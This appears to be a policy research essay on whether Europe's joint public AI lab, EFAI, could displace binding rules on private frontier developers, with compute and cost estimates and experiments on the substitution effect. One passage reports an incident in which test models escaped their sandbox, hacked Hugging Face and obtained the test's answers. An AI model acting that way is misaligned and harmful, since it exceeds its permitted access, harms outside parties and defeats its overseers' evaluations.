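# A trailing public AI lab as political cover for unregulated private frontier development

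## The worry and what would have to be true for it to hold

A public AI lab is a research organisation that governments set up and at least partly fund to build or study advanced artificial intelligence. Several governments usually share the cost. Advocates often call such a lab a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative to build a lab of roughly this kind (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). The lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

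Private companies build the most capable AI systems. Many researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A government that takes the danger seriously can do its own research in a public lab, regulate the companies, or both. The worry is that it will do the research, present the lab as its answer, and never regulate the companies. The lab then serves as legitimacy cover, because people count a visible public project as action on the risk and press less for rules that would reduce it.

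### The frontier, lag and the rules that could accompany a lab

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those a company uses internally but has not released. Lag is the gap between the public lab's best system and the best private one. It can be measured in months or in computing power, which is usually counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). If a public lab's largest training run took 10^25 FLOP and a company's took 10^27, the lab would lag by a factor of a hundred. Comparing the public lab's best system with products on sale understates the lag, since companies hold stronger systems back.

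How much a public lab's lag matters depends on what the lab is for. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would spread access to cutting-edge systems, from an "AI Safety Project", which would gather leading researchers to work on safety. A collaborative that trails private companies offers users little they cannot buy elsewhere. A safety project can work with weaker models of its own, provided the companies let it study theirs.

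A pairing is a binding rule on private developers that governments adopt together with the lab. One candidate is a compute limit, a legal ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. An essay on the legal site Just Security explains that this is attractive because computing hardware is physical, so officials can inspect it much as they inspect laboratories that handle dangerous substances. Some proposals exempt the public lab from the ceiling. *We can prevent AI disaster* describes this kind of exclusivity, in which only a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, could legally do high-risk research on advanced AI.

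An access obligation is milder because it requires a developer to let a public body examine its systems, records or methods but leaves the developer free to carry on. Licensing makes official permission a condition of training, using or releasing a system above a set level. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests rules of this kind that would depend on the computing power involved: risk assessments and pre-approvals, reports on data-centre usage, and "release gate" regulation. When permission is needed matters greatly, because a licence required only for release does not cover a system that the company keeps in-house.

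### Four claims

The worry is really a chain of four claims, and any of them can be false:

1. The public lab trails the best private developers.
2. The catastrophic risk comes from private developers.
3. Politicians and the public credit the lab as action on that risk.
4. The credit makes binding rules on private developers less likely.

A public lab will probably trail private ones. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, according to Just Security, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked that year. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, puts industry's share of notable models at nearly 90 per cent for 2024. Money is a large part of the reason. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone.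 But a public lab need not trail if it absorbs its rivals. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier efforts into a single collaboration. A lab with MAGIC's exclusive legal right to frontier development would lead once it had caught up with what companies had already built.

An incident in July 2026 supports the claim that the danger comes from private developers. OpenAI had weakened its models' usual refusals to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models found an unknown flaw in the environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, counted roughly 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) taking part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI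 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The intrusion did not involve a product release. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The other was a research prototype that "was never intended for public release" (OpenAI, 2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. A rule that applied only when a company launches a product would not have covered it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that California's frontier AI law, which requires developers to report certain grave incidents to the state, did not cover it either because the law excludes this kind of safety test.

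But the incident was a break-in, and nobody died. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins during their own pre-release tests. These cases show that private, unreleased systems can do unauthorised harm to outsiders, but not that private developers are the only source of catastrophic risk. If the larger danger lay in military programmes, or in criminals using models that anyone can download, rules on frontier companies would improve safety less, and a public lab that displaced those rules would do less harm.

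Credit is harder to assess than lag because it depends on what the founders say the lab is for. The announcement of Europe's joint lab is mostly about technological sovereignty, talent and start-ups. Such a lab may earn its founders credit for industrial policy but hardly any for safety, in which case the argument fails at this step. The fear of undeserved reassurance does arise in politics, about laws as well as labs. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier AI bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He signed a softer bill the following year.

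The worry also assumes that getting credit for the lab makes a government less likely to pass a law. A minister can point to the lab when asked what the government is doing, and the officials and parliamentary time that go into it are not available for a bill. But there might have been no bill anyway, since Just Security describes most states as more afraid of regulating too much than too little because they expect strict rules to drive innovation abroad. Where that fear is already enough to prevent a bill, the lab displaces nothing. Experiments on whether a weak measure lowers support for a strong one, known as the substitution effect, bear directly on this assumption.

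### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

In 2026 a critic within the AI safety field argued that the whole idea draws effort away from what is needed. The critic first distinguishes three projects that go under the same name. The first is a pause in private development combined with a merger of the leading companies into a joint project. The critic grants that this would make people safer but doubts that it will happen, given the rivalry between the companies' chiefs. The second is a new lab that builds its own models. Politicians like this version and present it as a route to sovereignty or trustworthy AI, but without a pause it would end up two or three generations behind. The third is a research centre for AI safety with no power over anyone.

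The verdict on the research centre rests on the premise that the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, not research. If companies are free to ignore a safety technique, inventing another changes little. The critic wants governments to agree on international red lines now and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments have worked in this order before. The European Union passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals followed a looser framework convention.

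Even if enforcement is the bottleneck and a trailing lab therefore does little good, the lab is a distraction only if it uses up something that enforcement needs, such as ministers' attention or the public's sense that the problem is urgent. The critic also observes that the lab's support comes from European industrial policy, while the inspectorate appeals to people who work on AI safety. That weakens the charge somewhat, because projects with separate constituencies compete less for supporters, though they may still compete for the same minister's attention. The inspectorate would also not be enough by itself. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes a body that would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, and concludes from the Iranian case that it would not suffice to prevent international crises over AI.

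The opposing view is that regulation needs public expertise, which a state can develop in a public lab. Kim argues that governments that take no part in building a technology lose track of where it is heading. Elliot Jones, in a Chatham House essay in the collection by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, says a CERN for AI could supply tests of model robustness, auditing tools, and research careers outside the big technology firms. A regulator could use all of these. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a project in which Belfield treats the lab and a monitoring agency as "two reinforcing institutions" and would allow chip imports only to countries that accept verifiable rules on computing power. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), holds that Europe could use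 such a lab to develop its own trustworthy AI.

Jones is more cautious than most advocates. He thinks the institution would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on the companies for information about those systems. He also warns that a narrow focus on technical fixes could distract from regulation. Both sides of the dispute can find support in his essay, but it establishes that the expertise argument depends on access, because without a legal duty to share, a public lab learns only what the companies choose to tell it.

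Genetically modified crops are a counter-example to the idea that a state must build a technology in order to regulate it. Kim points out that when these crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before deployment, all without setting up rival research programmes. Kim says AI is a harder case because even the companies do not fully understand what their systems can do. Public expertise is therefore probably worth paying for, but a state might get it from a testing institute that never trains a frontier model.

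### When a lab does net harm

These disagreements are easier to handle with three quantities. Let b be the reduction in catastrophic risk from the lab itself, and R the reduction from binding rules, both in percentage points. Let p be the amount by which the lab lowers the chance of such rules. If the chance of rules without the lab is q, the expected reduction in risk is qR without the lab and b + (q − p)R with it. The lab therefore changes the expected reduction by b − pR, and does net harm whenever pR exceeds b.

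The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured b or R for an AI lab.

| What the lab does to the chance of rules | b | R | p | Net benefit, b − pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10 points | 0.5 | 10 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Lowers it by 5 points | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.5 | 10 | 0% | +0.5 |
| Raises it by 10 points | 0.5 | 10 | −10% | +1.5 |

A lab whose research cuts risk by half a point looks worthwhile if its effect on regulation is ignored. But if it also lowers the chance of rules from 30 to 20 per cent, and those rules would cut risk by ten points, the expected loss is one point and the world is half a point worse off. If the lab instead raises the chance of rules by ten percentage points, perhaps because its staff can tell legislators what to require, it is three times as valuable as its research alone. The lab breaks even if it lowers the chance of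 rules by b/R, where b is the risk reduction from its research and R is the reduction from rules. Here that is 5 percentage points. The threshold is lower when the lab's research cuts risk by less or the rules would cut it by more.

Because p is measured in percentage points, a fall of a tenth from 30 per cent is only three points. The resulting loss is 0.3, which is less than this lab contributes. p can never exceed q, because the chance of binding rules cannot fall below zero. Where that chance was only 4 per cent, the lab can forfeit at most 0.4 points, still less than its own contribution. The worry is therefore most serious where binding rules had a realistic chance.

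The formula also assumes that the lab doesn't affect the quality of the rules, whereas under the expertise argument it would improve them. Suppose the lab lowers the chance of rules from 30 to 20 per cent, but its knowledge means they would reduce risk by 14 points instead of 10. The expected reduction is 3 points without the lab and 3.3 with it (0.5 plus 2.8), so the lab helps overall even though it makes rules less likely. The lab could also do slight harm without stopping any law. If the chance stays at 30 per cent but legislators, reassured by the lab, pass rules that reduce risk by only 8 points, the total falls to 2.9.

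The four claims correspond to terms in this arithmetic. Lag tends to keep b small, private risk makes R large, and credit and its effect on legislation determine p. Since b and R are guesses for now, history and experiments can help most in estimating p, or at least its sign.

### Deliberate cover and unintended displacement

Legitimacy cover can be deliberate. A government that does not want to regulate may found a lab, or exaggerate the importance of a modest one, so that it has something to show, and companies may back the lab for the same reason. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes a similar accusation, that the Commission has attached the "CERN for AI" label to initiatives that fall far short of it. That accusation concerns the scale of a research programme. Showing that a government intended to avoid regulation would require separate evidence, such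 as internal papers or a bill that ministers dropped as the lab opened.

A public lab can displace regulation even if nobody intends it to. Its founders may sincerely want both a lab and a law, but the lab can still take up the summit agenda and the budget and lead voters to conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. The effect is the same when founders want the lab as political cover, but the remedy differs. Well-meaning founders can commit themselves in advance by adopting the lab and the rule together, while founders who want cover will resist that or agree to a rule too weak to matter.

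Intent is also a poor guide to effect. A minister who cites the lab while rejecting a bill has used it as cover, but p is zero if he would have rejected the bill anyway. A large displacement may leave no such statement on record, because the bill that would otherwise have been introduced was never drafted.

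## Europe's joint AI lab, from the "CERN for AI" proposals to the 2026 launch

The European lab began as a response to Europe's weak competitiveness. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a European AI Research Council where Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". CFG quoted her at the start of a proposal it published the same year, and other designs followed. Each had to explain how a public lab would cope with much richer private rivals, and was also a chance to ask for rules on those rivals.

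### CFG's proposal and its price

CFG estimated that the lab would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each holding two B200 processors, to match the leading companies' hardware by 2026. At €65,000 each, the superchips would cost €13 billion. The lab would also need €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for networking, €4.5 billion for a staff of 3,000, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The total is €31.5 billion over three years, which CFG rounded to a range of €30 billion to €35 billion.

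CFG wanted so much hardware because Europe was short of it. The EU's eight public supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips between them, most of them older types, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. CFG also thought a cheap lab would be riskier than an expensive one. In a market where the winner takes most of the customers, a slightly inferior model may find almost no users, so the money spent on a cheap lab could be almost entirely wasted.

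Even with that hardware, CFG did not expect the lab to beat American companies at their own methods, because the companies have years of confidential know-how and would still have better infrastructure. CFG recommended that the lab instead run three to ten research programmes in directions the companies neglect, such as AI with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour, or tools for reading what happens inside a model. It argued that the companies mostly copy one another, so a lab that tried several different things had a fair chance of finding something they had missed. But CFG wrote that any promising method would need a great deal of computing power to become competitive. Its answer to the criticism that the lab would trail the companies therefore depends on both the new methods and the hardware.

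CFG proposed almost no binding requirements for private developers. It wanted a unit inside the lab to collect reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, including deceptive or autonomous behaviour by models. The unit would be independent of regulators so that companies had less to fear from reporting. That would probably make the reports more candid, but a company with something to hide could choose not to report. CFG also thought governments should restrict open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, if evidence showed that the next generation of models could help someone design a biological weapon. The lab could help gather that evidence. A company could still train the same model and use it in-house, as OpenAI did with the prototype behind the July 2026 break-in.

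CFG argued that the EU "cannot bet on regulation alone" and should build a lab as well, for two reasons. Regulation is slow, since drafting of the AI Act began in 2020 and some of its requirements would take effect only in 2027. A developer can also avoid European law by staying out of the European market, while criminals still use its model against European targets. The second reason is a weak argument for a lab, though, because a lab in Europe cannot restrain a developer in California either. CFG expected the lab to influence such developers by example, because its unusually high standards of transparency would put rivals under economic pressure to match them. But rivals would feel that pressure only if their customers might switch, and customers will not switch to a much weaker model.

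In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggested that the lab could overtake the industry leaders in some areas because those companies invest far more in capability than in safety. This is a better reply to the objection that the lab would trail private companies, since weaker models can be enough for safety research, but the companies would still have to adopt the lab's findings.

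CFG's follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), came out in early 2025, a week after OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to put $100 billion into American data centres. The paper warned against "defeatism" in the face of such sums, pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with comparatively few resources. It also argued that changes in the field favoured newcomers, because progress now depended less on imitating human text and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

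The proposed lab would have programme directors who fund outside teams, as the American research agency DARPA does, and in-house teams to do the sensitive work. Member states would keep control through a board advised by two independent panels of experts, and these arrangements would govern only the lab itself.

### The Blueprint of November 2025

By late 2025 the case for a joint lab had shifted towards the risks of depending on foreign suppliers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) was written for "bridge powers", its term for countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. Its 29 authors, who include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. A country risks data theft or a sudden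 loss of service if it relies on American or Chinese AI systems, and falls behind economically and militarily if it does without them.

The paper argued that bridge powers could build competitive models if they pooled their computers, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China, and some might come home for the right project. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral had come close to the frontier while spending less. Even a partnership that fell short, the paper argued, would attract talent, build useful infrastructure and give its members more weight in negotiations. But it also said that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the dependency and weakness it warned about. By that standard, a trailing lab may be a decent research investment, but it would not solve the main problem.

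The standard is also getting more expensive to meet. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Over the same years, it projects that the cost of the leading cluster, the linked processors used for such runs, will rise from $3 billion to $5.7 billion and then $20.6 billion. The memo warns that its method has serious limitations, and it cites a forecast by the head of Anthropic that a single run will cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

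The proposal includes no binding rule on private developers. Instead, the partnership would push companies to behave better by competing with them for scarce researchers, many of whom would rather work somewhere responsible. This pressure could matter, but it works slowly and only on companies that are short of staff. The partnership would also help its members shape international AI policy.

The memo touches on dangerous capabilities. The most advanced closed models, which their developers do not release for download, had reportedly crossed the security thresholds at which developers must guard them closely. The memo concludes that governments will soon stop anyone from openly releasing models this strong, and that bridge powers therefore need their own. The same fact could have supported limits on the companies that built those models.

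### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in the same month. In January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the launch was due in late March. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed its early research priorities, including agentic AI, reinforcement learning, AI for the physical world and "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) has the same main sponsors, the same non-profit form and much the same purpose, so it appears to be the same project under a new name, launched about eight months late.

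According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that is right, the cost more than doubles in eight months, and the delay was expensive.

EFAI's founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the lab's legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets member states run digital projects together. According to the Élysée, the first phase will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The participating countries also plan to give the lab 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers.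 GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the processors that do most AI work.

The lab will be a non-profit devoted to open science. Telecompaper says the lab will work on frontier models, but the founders say they want to go beyond large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

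Open science makes some safety work harder, because an AI company would be unlikely to show its unreleased systems to a lab that publishes what it learns. CFG had wanted two levels of security, with open research on the lower level and strict protection for dangerous models and incident reports on the upper. EFAI will need a closed section like the one CFG described if it is ever to examine private models.

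EFAI is also one of several European projects. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) describes EUROPA, a plan for an openly available frontier model in all 24 official EU languages. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND has its own five-to-seven-year scheme, which aims to skip the current race in language models by "leapfrogging to the next frontier", according to Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI*. CFG warned in 2024 that Europe was spreading its AI money too thinly to train anything competitive, and running several projects in parallel makes that more likely.

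### Computing power and money

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At the 80 per cent utilisation that CFG assumed, EFAI would need about 14,300 installed GPUs to deliver the same hours.

CFG's proposed lab would have had 35 times as many processors as EFAI's computing time provides. That time is equivalent to about 5,700 superchips, close to the roughly 5,000 that could be bought for a single EU supercomputer in 2024 under the AI Factories programme. CFG called that programme's investments "nowhere near sufficient".

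The largest figure in the table below is Leicht's (2026) rough guess, in *The Moonshot*, at what a European lab would need to reach the frontier. He warns that his numbers might be well off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

| Source of computing power | AI processors | Multiple of EFAI's hours |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's public hours, used without pause | 11,400 | 1 |
| Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | 24,000 | 2 |
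| xAI's new cluster in 2024 | 100,000 | 9 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | at least 100,000 | at least 9 |
| CFG's proposal | 400,000 | 35 |
| Leicht's estimate for a frontier lab | 3,000,000 | 260 |

These processors differ in speed. If national supercomputers with older chips supply EFAI's hours, the real gap is wider than the table shows. The hours may also come from several machines in different countries. CFG warned that training one large model across distant sites is very inefficient, because the processors must constantly exchange data at high speed. Abecassis and colleagues were more hopeful about linking data centres across borders, but still expected concentrated computing power to keep an advantage.

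If each processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100 (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024), EFAI's yearly allowance of processor hours comes to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. CFG estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 10^25 FLOP to train. EFAI could train something well beyond GPT-4 if it used the whole year's allowance on one run and did no other experiments. CFG expected the giant clusters that American companies planned for 2028 to 2030 to support runs of 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, about 700 to 7,000 times EFAI's yearly allowance.

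Even if EFAI spent a billion euros on hardware and nothing on researchers, it would have only 7 per cent of the processors CFG proposed. CFG's capital costs come to roughly €61,000 per installed processor, so the money would buy about 16,000 more.

The private €800 million comes to €160 million a year. At CFG's average of €500,000 per employee, that pays for about 320 people, compared with the 3,000 CFG wanted.

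The public computing time is probably worth more than the private cash. CFG's budget, excluding staff, works out to around €3.20 per processor-hour. At that price, the 100 million hours are worth about €320 million a year, twice the private cash.

Private labs spend far more. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. At July 2026 exchange rates, €1 billion was about $1.14 billion, so Anthropic spends roughly EFAI's starting budget on this one cluster every month. Even at $5 per processor-hour, well above CFG's cost, the rent would cover some 340,000 processors running continuously, 30 times EFAI's allowance. Unlike EFAI, Anthropic needs some of its capacity to serve customers, so the gap in research capacity is smaller than the gap in rent, but still very large.

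The EU's planned AI gigafactories could narrow the joint lab's gap in computing power. In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven of these data centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It offered €10 billion in public funding and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). One gigafactory could supply about 876 million GPU hours a year. The Centre for Future Generations expected the joint lab to use the gigafactories.

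But companies still have to win the contracts and build the sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of the money was committed, and that the chips would be American. EFAI would also compete for this capacity with companies that rent it.

### Starting from open-weight models

Judging EFAI by its computing power alone overstates how far behind its models must be, because the lab doesn't have to train everything itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical settings a model acquires in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify those models. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues found that some of these open-weight models trailed closed ones by only three months in certain capabilities, though the general lag was more than six months.

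If the three-month figure still holds, EFAI could start three months behind the market with a model someone else trained, at almost no training cost, and spend its own hours improving or studying it. This would suit safety research well, because a team can do much of the work of finding out why a model deceives its users, or whether a safeguard withstands attack, without training the model itself. EFAI would be further behind the systems that companies keep in-house, and nobody outside the companies can measure that lag well.

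Other developers' open models are less useful for sovereignty. Many of them are Chinese, and EFAI's founders want to depend less on both China and the United States. Nobody can disable weights that Europe has already downloaded, but developers may stop releasing new ones. Abecassis and colleagues expected governments to block open releases as models grew more dangerous, and they noted that some licences already forbid military or commercial uses. If releases stopped, a lab that relied on them would quickly fall behind unless it had learned to train large models itself.

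### "Sovereignty theatre"

Leicht wrote his essay after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. America's allies lost access as a side effect. He argues that if the frontier is decisive and Washington can cut others off from it, a country that wants sovereign AI must build at the frontier with methods already known to work, and "anything else is sovereignty theatre". He estimates this would cost $500 billion over four years. He wrote about half-measures in general, before EFAI's launch, but he did complain that the Commission had watered down both the gigafactories and "the frontier AI initiative".

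Leicht is particularly critical of labs that settle for following a few months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts the best models, a follower is too weak to compete and can no longer see the frontier well enough to copy it. If Washington does not restrict them, Europe might as well buy American models. This argument leaves out intermediate cases. A cut-off could last only a few weeks or cover only some uses, and a model a few months old would then be much better than nothing. Leicht does allow that followers are useful for work with sensitive data and for tasks that don't need the best model.

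He says a breakthrough in methods is possible, but a company with far more computing power and talent would probably find it first. He also thinks people draw the wrong lesson from cheap Chinese models. The widely quoted costs cover only the final training run, but a lab also pays for failed experiments, further training and the AI agents that now do much of its programming. This weakens the argument that Petropoulos and colleagues based on DeepSeek.

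EFAI's best defence is that it isn't trying to win this contest. Its founders describe projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power and engineering for universities, and there is probably room for a lab of this size between the two. CFG estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 next-generation Nvidia chips, so 11,400 processors are enough to test an idea seriously, even if they are too few to compete with Anthropic in scaling it up. A non-profit also has no product deadline, so it can spend three years on a method that makes models more reliable but not more profitable, which companies have less reason to do.

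Leicht's conclusion also supports the defence. He says he does not believe European governments will spend $500 billion on AI, so EFAI should be compared with having no joint lab. A billion euros of open research looks reasonable by that comparison, but much worse if the founders tell voters it will free Europe from American AI.

Theatre in Leicht's sense gives people false comfort about their country's independence, while legitimacy cover gives them false comfort about safety, and a lab can give either kind of comfort without the other.

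### The four claims applied to EFAI

EFAI will almost certainly trail the best private developers in computing power and general-purpose models. It might lead in some neglected area of research, and open-weight models will keep it from falling hopelessly behind as long as companies continue to release them.

EFAI's own plans give some support to the second claim, that the danger comes from private developers. The founders want the lab to help create Europe's next technology start-ups. The earlier Frontier AI Initiative planned to hand over the ventures it had incubated once "private capital can take over", according to its announcement as quoted by the Centre for Future Generations. If EFAI succeeds, there will be more private developers of advanced AI, and the lab's non-profit status won't bind them after they leave.

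The third claim is the weakest. No official appears to have presented EFAI as action on catastrophic risk. At the close of the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race. Von der Leyen spoke about dependence, after a year in which the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported both speeches and described the seven-country venture as a way to foster start-ups.

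Officials have come closer to talking about safety elsewhere. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes the earlier project's purpose as developing and governing frontier AI, and in the 2025 announcement officials promised models that were more reliable and "more aligned with our values". "Reliable" here mostly means that hospitals and manufacturers can trust the product. A voter who heard these speeches would have little reason to think that EFAI protects anyone from an AI catastrophe.

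Without that credit, EFAI can hardly lower the chance of binding rules in the way the worry describes. It also did not take the place of a missing law, since the EU had already passed its AI Act. It could still weaken regulation by creating a conflict of interest. A government that has put public money into a race and wants its own start-ups to win has a reason to resist rules that would slow them down. Macron's talk of acceleration suggests such a motive. The conflict could arise even if every voter understood what the lab was for.

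The credit could also come later. After another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, a minister under pressure might cite EFAI's promise of reliable AI as proof that Europe was acting. The lab offers little safety benefit to offset that. Suppose its research cuts catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points, and binding rules would cut it by 10. EFAI would then do net harm if it lowered the chance of those rules by more than one percentage point.

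## Experiments on whether a weak measure lowers support for a strong one

Experiments can show whether hearing about a weak measure lowers people's support for a strong one, though nobody can measure to within a percentage point how much a lab changes the chance of a law. Most of these experiments concern the environment, where modest measures have long competed with proposals for taxes and bans.

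### Voluntary programmes by companies

A company that limits its own pollution may be hoping to avoid government regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter environmental laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

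The officials' response matters most here because officials help write the rules. But officials can see from a voluntary programme that companies have changed their behaviour, which is a fair reason to regulate less, while a public lab doesn't change how companies behave. The finding would apply more closely to a lab that the leading developers had joined, since people could mistake it for an industry-wide commitment. EFAI's known partners, such as AMD and Schwarz Digits, are not leading developers.

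*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a similar result from an experiment built around a Swiss national referendum.

Company measures can also raise support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* looked at practices such as cage-free egg farming and sustainable forestry. In two studies, news that companies were adopting a practice could increase support for requiring it by law, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that the news draws attention to a problem people had not thought needed a law.

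The two results may be compatible. The law in the second case required what some companies were already doing, so those companies had shown that compliance was feasible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary programme, and the programme could have made those laws look unnecessary. A public lab might have either effect. If it develops a working test for dangerous capabilities, a law requiring that test becomes easier to enact, but the lab could still weaken the case for a compute limit.

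### A nudge beside a carbon tax

Six experiments by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University offer a closer parallel to a public lab, because the government supplies both the weak measure and the strong one. The strong measure was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a nudge, a policy that steers people without restricting their choices. Here, electricity companies would enrol households in a green-energy plan unless they opted out.

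In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them passed it. The other half could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55 per cent of them passed the tax.

Some later experiments instead varied whether people decided on the tax or the nudge first. The researchers also tried a second pair of policies, an expansion of social security and a nudge that enrols workers in a retirement savings plan.

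| Strong measure and participants | Support when offered alone or first | Support when the nudge was available or came first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% | −15 |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% | −8 |
| Carbon tax, with its costs to consumers spelled out | 46% | 38% | −8 |
| The same costly tax, new participants | 45% | 26% | −19 |
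| The same costly tax, but with a retirement nudge | 44% | 44% | about 0 |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 61% | 43% | −18 |
| Social security expansion, order varied | 59% | 41% | −18 |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% | −17 |
| Social security expansion, public policy graduates | 64% | 54% | −10 |
| Carbon tax, last experiment | 70% | 60% | −9 |

Some changes differ by a point from the percentages beside them because of rounding. None of the four falls of ten points or less is statistically significant. That is weak evidence against an effect, because an experiment with about 200 people per group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 13 points or more. When the researchers pooled their environmental experiments, they found a clear but modest effect.

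Support for the carbon tax fell when the weak measure addressed the same problem as the tax. The retirement nudge did not reduce support, so a general reluctance to pass two policies at once does not explain the drop.

Support for the carbon tax fell by about as much among the public policy graduates as among the general public. The graduates were 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's policy school, and more than half had held jobs that involved public policy.

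The effect ran in only one direction, as considering the tax first did not lower support for the green-energy nudge. In the experiment that varied the order, about 86 per cent of participants from the general public supported the nudge either way. If the same is true of AI, a government can settle the binding rule first without losing support for its lab.

### Telling people how little the nudge achieves

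Participants in the first experiment thought the nudge would cut pollution about as much as the tax, although the tax would do far more. The last experiment tested whether correcting this mistake would restore support for the tax. Before deciding on either policy, some participants learned that the nudge would have a small total effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. This correction removed the whole substitution effect. Of the participants who received it, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge first without this information.

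Support for the nudge was 79 per cent among people who had heard how little it would do and 82 per cent among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Emily Ho, one of the researchers, concluded that governments can use nudges safely if they set "realistic expectations" about them.

Making the tax look cheaper worked just as well. When participants learned that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes, 73 per cent supported it. The researchers suspect that people who dread the cost of a tax persuade themselves that the cheap option will be enough. This wishful thinking may explain why some participants dropped the tax even though they knew it was more effective.

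### Household energy saving and a near-null result

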